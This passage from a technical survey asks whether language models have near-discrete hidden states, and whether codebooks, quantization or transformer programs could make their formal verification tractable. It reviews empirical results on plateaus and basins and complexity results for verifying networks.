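The approximate problem is NP-hard when string length is limited, even for networks that store each number in two bits. But the network in that proof ignores its input, and the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow many paths for the same string. The result therefore doesn't show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton is hard.

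### Using the automaton instead of the network

Extraction avoids the equivalence problem if people use the automaton and discard the network, a case Kolen considered harmless. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) does this with real language data. A transducer is a finite automaton that writes output as it reads, for example turning "run" and a set of grammatical tags into "runs". Transducers run quickly on phones and embedded devices, but an expert may need about 40 hours to write one for the word forms of a single language.

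One method trains a simple recurrent network to produce the right piece of output for each input symbol, with a penalty on large weight matrices meant to make the hidden states settle at fixed points. It then runs k-means on the hidden states from the training words and from artificial words. If a cluster has conflicting transitions on the same symbol, a classifier splits it, as in the method of Weiss and colleagues. The program drops rare conflicting transitions.

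On word forms, accuracy on unseen words ranged from 38 percent for Tagalog to 99 percent for Chichewa. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer matched the 86.5 percent accuracy of an expert's transducer, but it had 280 states and the expert's had 30. Converting spelling to pronunciation worked less well, with accuracies between 6 and 60 percent. The network has to choose a sound for each letter before it reads the next one, but the next letter can change the sound, as it does for the c in "cat" and "cent".

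These figures measure accuracy. Ginn and colleagues don't need fidelity to the network, because the transducer replaces it. Users can check the transducer with exact algorithms for finite machines, and whatever they prove holds for the system in use. This works only if a finite machine of manageable size can perform the task well enough to replace the network.

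## Do trained language models have near-discrete states?

Researchers who extract automata from small recurrent networks usually know which automaton to look for. Nobody has a small automaton for English, so researchers studying language models look directly for groups of hidden states. They typically change a hidden state slightly and measure how much the output changes. All the models in this section had ordinary training, with nothing added to push their states into groups.

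### Plateaus between two prompts

Janiak and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was", followed by either "very" or "in". They recorded the residual-stream vector at the last word after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt again with a mixture of the two vectors in place of A, and measured how far the final layer's output F moved:

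$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A)) \rVert, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Across 50 evenly spaced values of α, the curves were nearly flat at both ends, with a sharp jump in between. A model that responded evenly would have given a straight line.

The same pattern appeared in the median curve for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so the plateaus come from training rather than from the architecture alone.

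This is good evidence for the first of the five conditions, that states form groups, but weaker evidence about how many groups there are. For similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, and Janiak and colleagues conclude that both states probably lie in one region. But they plot the change as a share of the total change between the two prompts, so a straight line doesn't show that the total change is small. The curves for similar and dissimilar prompts also differed less in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make finer distinctions. If so, more capable models have more regions, which makes it harder to keep the number small enough to explore.

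A stable region is also complicated for a verifier. As the state moves from one prompt to the other in Qwen2-0.5B, it seems to cross only one boundary between regions, but hundreds or thousands of gates (units that scale the values of other units) change sign in the last layer alone. Branch-and-bound splits a problem into cases by these signs, so it could need a huge number of cases to cover what looks like a single state.

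Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated the vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Gemma may therefore be an exception only under Janiak and colleagues' method.

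### Basins around real hidden states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, sent whole circles of vectors through several layers at once. For a hidden state x and a unit vector u perpendicular to it, the circle is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert \left( \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \cos\theta + u \sin\theta \right)$$

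As θ changes, the output of the block of layers, f(γ(θ)), moves faster where the layers stretch the circle more. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, hidden states from real text lay in basins, where this speed is low, and a ridge of high speed typically separated any two states. Synthetic vectors with similar statistics generally shared one basin. A real pair had a higher ridge than a synthetic pair in 94 to 99.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

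*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) likewise found flatter plateaus around real hidden states than around synthetic ones in GPT-2 small. A verifier's boxes contain many synthetic vectors, so a proof could fail even if the model is stable at every state it reaches.

Some basins match behaviour that a specification might mention. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, states from refusals and states from helpful answers fell into different basins along one direction. When Finlayson and colleagues moved the state at the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and its states at later tokens tended to stay in that basin. Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to showing that groups persist from token to token, which the second condition requires. But the model also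 receives its own refusal as input, and that text alone could keep later states in the basin.

English, Chinese and Greek text also had separate basins in Llama. To test whether these basins affect the model's output, Finlayson and colleagues pushed states from English text towards the Chinese basin and checked the next token. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the model still produced a non-Chinese token 6.6 percent of the time when each push aimed for the bottom of the basin, and 8.2 percent of the time with the best fixed push. The basins therefore help to predict the script of the next token, but they don't determine the word, so a specification that bans a list of words needs much finer groups.

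A basin in this sense is a place where the layers stretch space less than they do nearby. The latch proof needed a stronger property, that each group maps entirely inside a single group. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured the absolute sizes of perturbations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Small perturbations grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last layers.

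*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the direction of a perturbed residual stream returns towards the original over later layers. This can be true alongside the seemingly opposite finding, because the residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer, so a perturbation of constant size makes up a shrinking share of it.

Finlayson and colleagues also removed all context except a start-of-text marker in some experiments, to isolate the feedforward layers, which process each token separately and seem to do most of the error correction. In normal use, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens could move the boundaries of a basin, and a proof would have to allow for that.

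### What a line through a region leaves out

All these measurements follow lines, circles or flat slices through a space of up to about 4,000 dimensions, but a proof about a region has to cover every direction. Suppose a model's output depends on only one direction v out of 4,096. A random unit vector has a component of about 1/√4,096 = 1/64 along v, so the output stays stable about 64 times as far along a random direction as it does along v. Testing a thousand random directions and keeping the shortest distance would still overstate the safe distance roughly twentyfold, and an attacker can search for v instead of testing at random.

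Sensitivity in real models also varies with direction, by a factor of up to about 70 among the directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried. Some of these directions represented concepts. The direction for gender, for example, came from the average difference between the hidden states for sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

They also tested mixtures of two concepts. If the plateau ends at distance a along one concept direction and b along the other, they model the boundary for a mixture with components x and y as

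$$\left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^p = 1$$

With p = 2 this is an ellipse, and the two directions have no special status. Random directions gave p ≈ 2, and concept directions gave p ≈ 2.3. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture can go only 5 percent further than the ellipse allows, but the difference suggests that the models respond to particular directions and partly suppress mixtures of them. If so, the width of a plateau depends on its most sensitive features, and nobody has a complete list of those.

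Proving that a region is stable requires a bound over all directions, and Ataei's results on GPT-2 small show that such bounds are still loose for a single layer. None of the plateau experiments addresses the fifth condition, a provable bound on the error of treating a group as one state.

### Clusters of topics

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) looked at prompts that share a subject but few words. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 prompts about four fictional worlds formed four clusters at layer 24. Programming languages clustered at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

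They conjecture that for each concept, the layers up to that point act like one contraction applied over and over:

$$\varphi(V) = MV + t, \qquad \lVert M \rVert < 1$$

A map like this brings any two vectors closer at every step, and repeating it moves them all toward a single fixed point, the attractor. If layers worked this way, grouping vectors by attractor would work very well for a proof. But Chytas and Singh fit M and t to each concept's prompts and require M to be a contraction, so the fit can't show that the layers contract. A contraction also pulls every vector toward its attractor, including vectors from prompts about other subjects, so the model would need some way to choose the right map for each prompt, which the formula doesn't include.

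Chytas and Singh used the clusters to block answers to questions about certain fictional authors, detecting over 90 percent of these questions by comparing hidden states with a stored average. But a cluster of Harry Potter prompts contains states that lead to very different next tokens, so it is too coarse for verifying most specifications. Clusters also contain smaller clusters. Arithmetic prompts, for example, split by number of digits, then by addition or subtraction, and then by the number added or subtracted, so the number of clusters depends on the scale at which they are counted.

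Attention alone can produce clusters too, because it moves each token towards a weighted average of the others. Geshkovski and colleagues have studied an idealised transformer that has only attention and normalisation, uses the same weights in every layer, and treats depth as continuous time. In the simplest version, each token's query, key and value all equal its own vector, which has length 1. The angle θ between two tokens then changes at the rate

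$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{2\sin\theta}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}$$

where β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. The angle always shrinks, so the two tokens end up together unless they start exactly opposite each other. The speed varies enormously. With β = 10, tokens 10 degrees apart halve their angle in less than one unit of time, while tokens at right angles move only about half a degree closer in 100 units. With many tokens, this can produce several tight groups that last a long time. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement eventually collapses to a single point.

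Unlike the theorem's model, real transformers have feedforward layers and different weights in each layer. A more basic problem is that the theorem is about tokens within one prompt clustering, while near-discrete states require hidden states from different prompts to cluster. The tokens of two prompts could each form tight clusters, but in different places.

### On/off features and graded neurons

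A hidden state could also be discrete in its parts. If it were a sum of features that are each on or off, it would amount to a string of bits. Sparse coders are small networks that approximate a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a long learned list, each multiplied by a strength. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) forces every strength to be 0 or 1.

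On average, the on/off features were easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the descriptions of on/off features predicted which tokens would activate them at least as well as the descriptions of graded features did. But when the on/off version replaced part of the original model, it harmed the model's predictions more than the graded version did. It also contained some features that fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. After weighting features by how often they fire, the graded version scored slightly better on interpretability. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in the activation strengths moved into those frequently firing features. If that is right, the model uses information in the strengths, and rounding them to on or off changes its behaviour.

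Even perfect on/off features could leave too many states. If 32 of 10,000 features are on at once, there are about 10<sup>92</sup> possible combinations, though most may never occur. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B into bits and estimated their entropy, a measure of how many different states typically occur. At each layer, the entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. This is mildly encouraging for the third condition, that the groups be few enough to explore. But the estimate treats the bits as independent and describes typical text, while a proof must also cover rare prompts.

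Recent work suggests that the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers are simpler than most researchers had thought. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata stresses that the figure depends on what counts as one main function. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes sceptics, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of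 the sampled cases.

A neuron with one meaning need not be an on/off neuron. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$\text{contribution} = a(x)\, w$$

The vector w can have a single clear meaning while the activation a(x) takes any value in a range. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic, which also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its possible contributions form a continuous line. The neuron would be near-discrete only if its activations clustered around a few values with gaps between them.

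Many weak activations seem to be dispensable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set all but the strongest activations to zero in a model with 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. But the remaining neurons keep their graded strengths. inneratom-ai also found that, with the same limit on the loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if all 286,000 were either on or off, there would be far more possible combinations than 1,000-token prompts.

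### Small changes during a long answer

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so small errors have time to affect the result. Jaca and colleagues added tiny perturbations to the numerical vectors of a prompt and had the model generate text by always choosing the most probable token. Typically, the perturbed and unperturbed runs produced identical text at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two runs quickly diverged.

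Jaca and colleagues call this chaos. But unlike in Kolen's three-unit network, the large separation begins once the two runs read different tokens, and any machine can end up in different states after different inputs. The second condition applies to states that receive the same token, so these runs don't violate it. They are also some evidence of stability up to the first changed token.

Near-ties are the difficulty, because if a group contains states on both sides of a tie between two tokens, an over-approximation has to follow both continuations. Twenty such ties in one answer could lead to about a million different texts. To prove that no token from the set T appears, the verifier doesn't have to determine which of the two tokens is chosen, as long as neither is in T, but it does have to check everything that could follow from each.

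### Beliefs that leave no gaps

A model can have good reason to keep continuous states even if its text comes from a source with very few. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 75 percent of the time and coin B 25 percent, and after each toss there is a 10 percent chance that the person switches coins. The source has two states. The best possible predictor has to track the probability p that coin A is in use. After heads, p becomes

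$$p' = 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \frac{3p}{1+2p}$$

Starting from p = 0.5, one head gives 0.7 and two heads give 0.8, while a head followed by a tail gives 0.45. In the long run, p stays between about 0.142 and 0.858. Heads maps this range onto 0.365 to 0.858, and tails onto 0.142 to 0.635. Because these two ranges overlap and together cover the whole range, the reachable values come arbitrarily close to every number in it, leaving no gaps that would separate them into groups.

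Such probabilities are called belief states. Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that small transformers trained on the output of sources like this one represent belief states in their residual streams. A linear map from the residual stream recovers the predicted geometry, which for some sources is a fractal. This is evidence against the first condition, at least for models that predict well and sources that leave the predictor uncertain.

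The coin predictor nevertheless has a good finite approximation. If we measure beliefs in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), each toss shrinks the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fifth. A machine that rounds the log-odds to the nearest 0.1 after every toss adds an error of at most 0.05 each time, so its total error never exceeds 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. It needs only 37 states, and its forecast for the next toss is always within about 3 percentage points of the exact one. This works because the possible switches make old tosses matter less over time. A language model may have to remember a name or an instruction for thousands of tokens, so we can't assume that differences between its states fade the same way.

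## What does it cost to train a language model with discrete states?

Ordinary training gives language models plateaus and basins, but no short list of states. A developer can build such a list into the network by forcing activations onto a codebook, a fixed list of vectors. This usually makes the model worse, by an amount that depends on how strictly the network is held to the codebook.

### Codebook features

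Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers, inserted codebooks into every layer and continued the training. Each codebook typically holds 10,000 vectors, called codes. When a component of the network produces an activation vector a, the codebook compares its direction with the direction of every code $c_i$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

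It then keeps the k most similar codes and passes on their sum in place of a. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a is (0.9, 0.2). With k = 1 the output is (1, 0), and with k = 2 it is (1, 1). The vector (9, 2) gives the same outputs, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length.

All activations that select the same codes become exactly the same vector, so a proof does not need to bound any variation among them at that point.

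Das and Mozer started with soft averages because gradient descent can't train through snapping. Tamkin and colleagues instead use the straight-through estimator, which snaps a to the codes when the network runs but computes the gradient as if a had passed through unchanged. Only the chosen codes receive updates. The codes' lengths don't affect the similarity and would otherwise tend to grow, so a second loss term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace.

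### A test with 100 known states

The first test used sequences from a random machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state had ten equally likely successors, and a four-layer transformer read the state numbers digit by digit. The test measured the percentage of valid transitions in sequences the transformer generated. Random digits would give 10 percent.

| Codebooks on | Codes kept (k) | Valid transitions |
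|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 96.77% |
| attention heads | 1 | 96.39% |
| attention heads and feedforward layers | 1 | 63.65% |
| attention heads and feedforward layers | 4 | 76.32% |
| attention heads and feedforward layers | 16 | 91.53% |
| attention heads and feedforward layers | 128 | 95.82% |

Codebooks on the attention heads alone reduce accuracy very little, probably because the network keeps track of the state mainly in its feedforward layers, which could still output any vector. With one code at every site, more than a third of the transitions were invalid. Using more codes per site (a larger k) recovers most of the lost accuracy but increases the number of possible outputs. With a codebook of 10,000 codes, choosing one code allows 10,000 outputs, while choosing eight allows more than 10<sup>27</sup>.

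In the network with one code per site, many codes had a clear meaning. For example, one code in the third feedforward layer fired on the 0 of state 40. When such a code fired, the machine was in the matching state 97 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neuron.

Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the current state's codes in the feedforward layers with the codes for a different state. The network's predictions shifted almost entirely to what would follow the other state. Changing the codes in only one feedforward layer, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect. The codes therefore help determine the network's predictions, at least in the 500 transitions tested. In later layers, states with similar next digits often shared a code. This is harmless for a proof only if those states also behave alike later in the sequence.

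Most codes never fired in 10,240 test sequences. The first feedforward layer used 11 of its 10,000 codes, and no attention head used more than 3,071. Deleting the unused codes after training would leave the network's behaviour on those sequences unchanged and give a proof fewer codes to cover. Starting with fewer codes instead made the trained networks less accurate.

### The cost in a language model

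The largest model in the study has 410 million parameters and 24 layers, and the codebook versions trained on Wikipedia articles. The loss in the table measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 |
| 16 small codebooks per feedforward layer, k = 64 each | 2.57 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 |
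| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 |
| One codebook per feedforward layer, k = 100 | 3.03 |

A loss of 2.41 corresponds to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.03 to choosing among about 21. Keeping eight codes per attention head raises the loss about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. None of these versions has codebooks on both the attention heads and the feedforward layers, the combination that reduced performance the most on the 100-state machine.

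The rest of the network has to adapt to the codes. When Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks and froze everything else, the model predicted 31 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 46 percent when they trained the whole model. This suggests that the activations of an ordinary language model don't already lie close to a short list of vectors.

Searching the codebooks also slows the model down. The 410-million-parameter model ran at about half its original speed with a fast search method and at less than a third without one. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) lists the slower speed and the altered architecture as drawbacks of using codebooks.

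A bigger problem for verification is that the codebooks apply only to what each component adds to the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues did not apply them to the stream itself because deep networks are easier to train that way. In a model with codebooks everywhere, the stream after ten layers is the sum of the token's own vector and all the codes chosen so far. Each code is therefore only part of a state, and each additional codebook multiplies the number of possible sums.

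### Later models with learned codes

Much larger language models have since used codebooks for a different purpose. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, use them to give the model something harder to predict than the next token. Their model, ConceptLM, averages the hidden states of four consecutive tokens and splits the average into segments. Each segment has a codebook of 64 codes, which training fits to the averages. An extra module predicts the average for the next four tokens as a mixture of codes, and the model uses this prediction to generate those tokens.

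ConceptLM, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower loss than an ordinary model of about the same size. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) extends the design to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens. This larger model reached the final training loss of OLMo 3 7B, the ordinary model it builds on, after 51.3 percent of the tokens. Part of that advantage comes from its larger size. It used 85 percent of the computation of an ordinary model with 8.9 billion parameters and came close to the same loss.

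These models are about as good as ordinary ones or better, but their states are not discrete. For each segment, the prediction passed on to the later layers is

$$\hat c = \sum_{n} \pi_n e_n$$

where $e_n$ are the codes and $\pi_n$ are probabilities that add up to 1. As the probabilities vary, $\hat c$ can be any point in the region between the codes. The model then adds it to an ordinary hidden state. Wang and Niepert's recurrent networks also used mixtures, but theirs settled close to single centroids, and training here doesn't push the mixtures towards single codes.

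Other recent work uses codebooks for interpretation or for memory. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) maps a model's activations to discrete concepts so that people can study them. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (Alonso, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) replaces the growing store of keys and values with a codebook-like memory of constant size. On texts of up to 64,000 tokens, this method performed competitively with full attention while using a small fraction of the memory. The constant size would be convenient for a verifier, but the memory changes as the model reads, so it is not a fixed list of states.

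The 410-million-parameter model from 2023 is still the largest of these language models to make a hard choice of learned codes in every layer.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Another way to make a network's values discrete is to store each number in very few bits, which developers do to save memory and computing time. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, with a loss close to that of 8-bit training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a loss with 4-bit training within 1 percent of that with 16-bit training for one model and within 0.6 percent for a larger one. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) presents a training recipe that narrows the remaining gap.

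The model in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) has 2 billion parameters and uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1, yet performs about as well as full-precision models of similar size. Restricting the weights does not by itself make the hidden states discrete, because weighted sums of continuous values are still continuous. *BitNet v2* (2025) also reduces the precision of the activations. In its 7-billion-parameter model, storing queries in 4 bits and keys and values in 3 bits lowered average benchmark accuracy from 58.7 to 58.1 percent.

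States can therefore be made exactly discrete with little sacrifice, but this method leaves far too many of them. A key vector of 128 numbers with 3 bits each has about 10<sup>115</sup> possible values. Tamkin and colleagues compare how many bits of information vectors and codes can carry. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each can carry 4,096 bits. A choice of one code from 10,000 carries at most 14 bits, and a choice of 100 codes carries at most 804.

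Rounding also applies to each number separately, regardless of what the numbers mean, so two vectors that differ by one rounding step in one place count as different states even if the model treats them alike. A verifier would still have to work out which states the model treats alike, and verifying low-precision networks is also hard, as the next section explains.

### Can more layers replace precision?

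Low precision can limit what a network computes. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, prove that for every p, there is a task that a one-layer transformer can do with p bits of precision but not with p − 1. The task is essentially to check whether two strings of bits are identical, and longer strings require more precision.

The theorem is about a single layer, but deeper transformers can do a lot with rounded activations. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) starts from idealised transformers that attend only to the best-matching tokens. Some of these simulate Turing machines. Multiplying all queries and keys by a large enough factor brings ordinary softmax attention so close to this ideal that the model outputs the same tokens on every valid input up to a chosen size. In one version of the paper's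 theorem, this holds even with rounded activations, as long as the attention weights are exact. Large weights keep the discrete values apart, as they do in the recurrent networks of Carrasco and colleagues.

*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks in which each layer makes a small addition to the state, using one operation from a fixed low-precision list. As the number of layers D grows, the smallest achievable error approaches a floor, and the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/D. The floor depends on the list of operations.

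The result changes if the network also rounds the whole state after every layer. Suppose each of D layers adds 1/D to a number that starts at 0, so the result should be 1, and the network rounds the number to the nearest 0.1 after each addition. With 10 layers, each adds 0.1 and the result is 1. With 25 layers, each adds 0.04, and the network rounds the number back to 0 each time. Snapping the residual stream to a codebook after every layer could erase small contributions in the same way.

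Soltanalian saves each rounding error and includes it in the next addition. This preserves small contributions, but the saved error becomes part of the network's state, so a proof has to cover it too.

### Training a transformer to be a program

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoid the problem of sums by giving each result its own variable in the residual stream instead of adding results together. Most variables can take only a small number of values. Each attention head reads a few variables and writes its result to a new one. For each value at the current token, the head's rule gives the value to look for at other tokens, and the head copies a variable from the nearest match. Some heads count matches instead. The feedforward layers are lookup tables.

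During training, the network holds a probability for each option in these rules, and a falling temperature gradually concentrates the probability on fewer options. At the end, the network keeps only the most probable option for each choice, and a converter translates it into a Python program that computes the same function.

One program learned to complete sequences such as "a1b2b2a", where the answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier "a". Its first attention head copies the previous token to each position. Its second head attends to a position where that copied token matches the current letter, and returns the number there. The residual stream has four variables with ten values each, so it can take at most 10,000 values at any position, which is few enough to list.

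Friedman and colleagues also trained programs for seven small tasks, such as sorting up to eight symbols. Five of the programs were more than 99 percent accurate, but the one that ranked symbols by frequency reached only 76 percent. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and their accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher on the hardest combination of length and vocabulary. The main difficulty seems to be training, because a person can write a perfect program of this kind by hand for many of the tasks. At finding names in news sentences, the trained program scored 76.1 and an ordinary transformer scored 70.5, though both were very small.

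In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) let the variables be continuous and make only the choice of what to read discrete. They then search for a formula that fits each feedforward module. The resulting code approximates the network, so a proof about the code applies to the deployed system only if the developer deploys the code instead of the network.

The original accuracy figures are also measured per token, which can hide wrong answers. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained programs to add one- or two-digit numbers. The best program got 75 percent of the tokens right but only 2.7 percent of the complete answers. Better training examples, a larger model and a different training length raised the share of correct complete answers to 76 percent.

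Making the choices discrete can itself destroy a good solution. Partway through one training run, the network solved 90.5 percent of the additions while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point solved 14.2 percent.

Because the programs are discrete, Lee and colleagues could check some of them on every input up to a certain length. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, had made no errors on its test set, but an SMT solver found that it failed on a sequence of seven 4s. It had counted correctly but had no label for the answer "seven", because no training example had needed one. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 sequences of up to seven symbols.

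The solver didn't get much further than that. On a related counting task, it took about 100 minutes to check sequences of six symbols and a start marker. With seven symbols, it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 sequences.

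## Does discreteness make verification computationally easier?

The transformer programs of Lee and colleagues were fully discrete, and an SMT solver still failed to finish checking one of them on sequences of seven symbols. A better solver might have managed it, but complexity theory limits how much better solvers can get. It sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they require grows with the length of their description. In verification, the description consists of the network and the requirement. The results use five terms:

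- NP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length.
- PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems where the solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.
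- EXPSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case of it, even with unlimited time and memory.

NP is inside PSPACE, which is inside NEXP, which is inside EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

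Most of the results concern whether a network accepts any input at all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) chose this question in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* because it is central to the search for counterexamples. For example, if a network must accept only texts where a value follows every key, a counterexample is an accepted text in which some key has no value after it.

### A logic puzzle inside a ReLU network

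Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, consider a ReLU network together with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, and ask whether some input meets all of them. They prove that this is NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If true is 1 and false is 0, "not x" is 1 − x, and one ReLU unit evaluates a clause with the three terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

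$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. The results of n clauses sum to n only if every clause is true, so finding an input for which the network outputs n solves the puzzle.

The network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so the proof must also restrict them to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this doesn't work, because the expression is 0 at x = 1/2, which satisfies the requirement. The proof can be repaired with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which needs only one ReLU unit. It equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

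This repair is the only part of the proof that deals with continuous values. A network whose inputs are bits is just as hard to verify, and the proof is simpler. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. CoNP-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness for proving that no violation exists.

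### Rounded arithmetic

A quantized network stores its numbers in a few bits. Each layer computes a weighted sum, rounds it and clips it to the allowed range. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying such a network bit for bit is PSPACE-hard if the requirement being checked can apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings of bits.

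The proof uses puzzles of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that ...". A solution is a table that gives the right x₂ for each x₁. With k "for every" variables, the table has up to 2<sup>k</sup> entries. The network stores the entire table in one long number and checks all entries at once with a single bitwise operation. For k = 20, the number has 1,048,576 bits, but the problem description only needs to include this width, which takes 21 bits to write.

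Real quantized networks use about 4 to 8 bits, so the theorem has little bearing on them. For a feedforward network of that kind, the problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed violation by running the network. It is also NP-hard, since 3-SAT can be encoded in such a network using only small whole numbers. Rounding to a few bits therefore leaves the problem NP-complete, as it is with exact arithmetic.

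Another advantage of working with the actual bits is that the proof covers the network people run. Henzinger and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who took a network that a verifier had proved robust in exact arithmetic and found adversarial inputs that its floating-point version misclassified.

### Graphs of any size

Long inputs can make verification harder even when every number is short. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take graphs as input, such as a map of power plants and their customers. Each layer computes a node's new vector from its old one and the sum of its neighbours' vectors. Some networks also have a global readout, which gives every node the sum of the vectors across the whole graph. The problem is to decide whether any graph, however large, contains a node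 that the network accepts.

Verification is PSPACE-complete without the readout and NEXP-complete with it. Huge numbers can't be the cause of this increase, because the paper counts the bit width in full when measuring complexity. The readout adds little computation to running the network, but it lets a requirement at one node depend on all the other nodes. If the search covers only graphs up to a given number of nodes, the problem is NP-complete.

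Attention resembles a global readout in that one token can draw on all the others.

### Transformers with fixed precision

Theorists often replace softmax attention with something simpler. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the tokens that best match the query. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on a single best match, choosing the leftmost or the rightmost if there is a tie. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that only softmax is in wide use.

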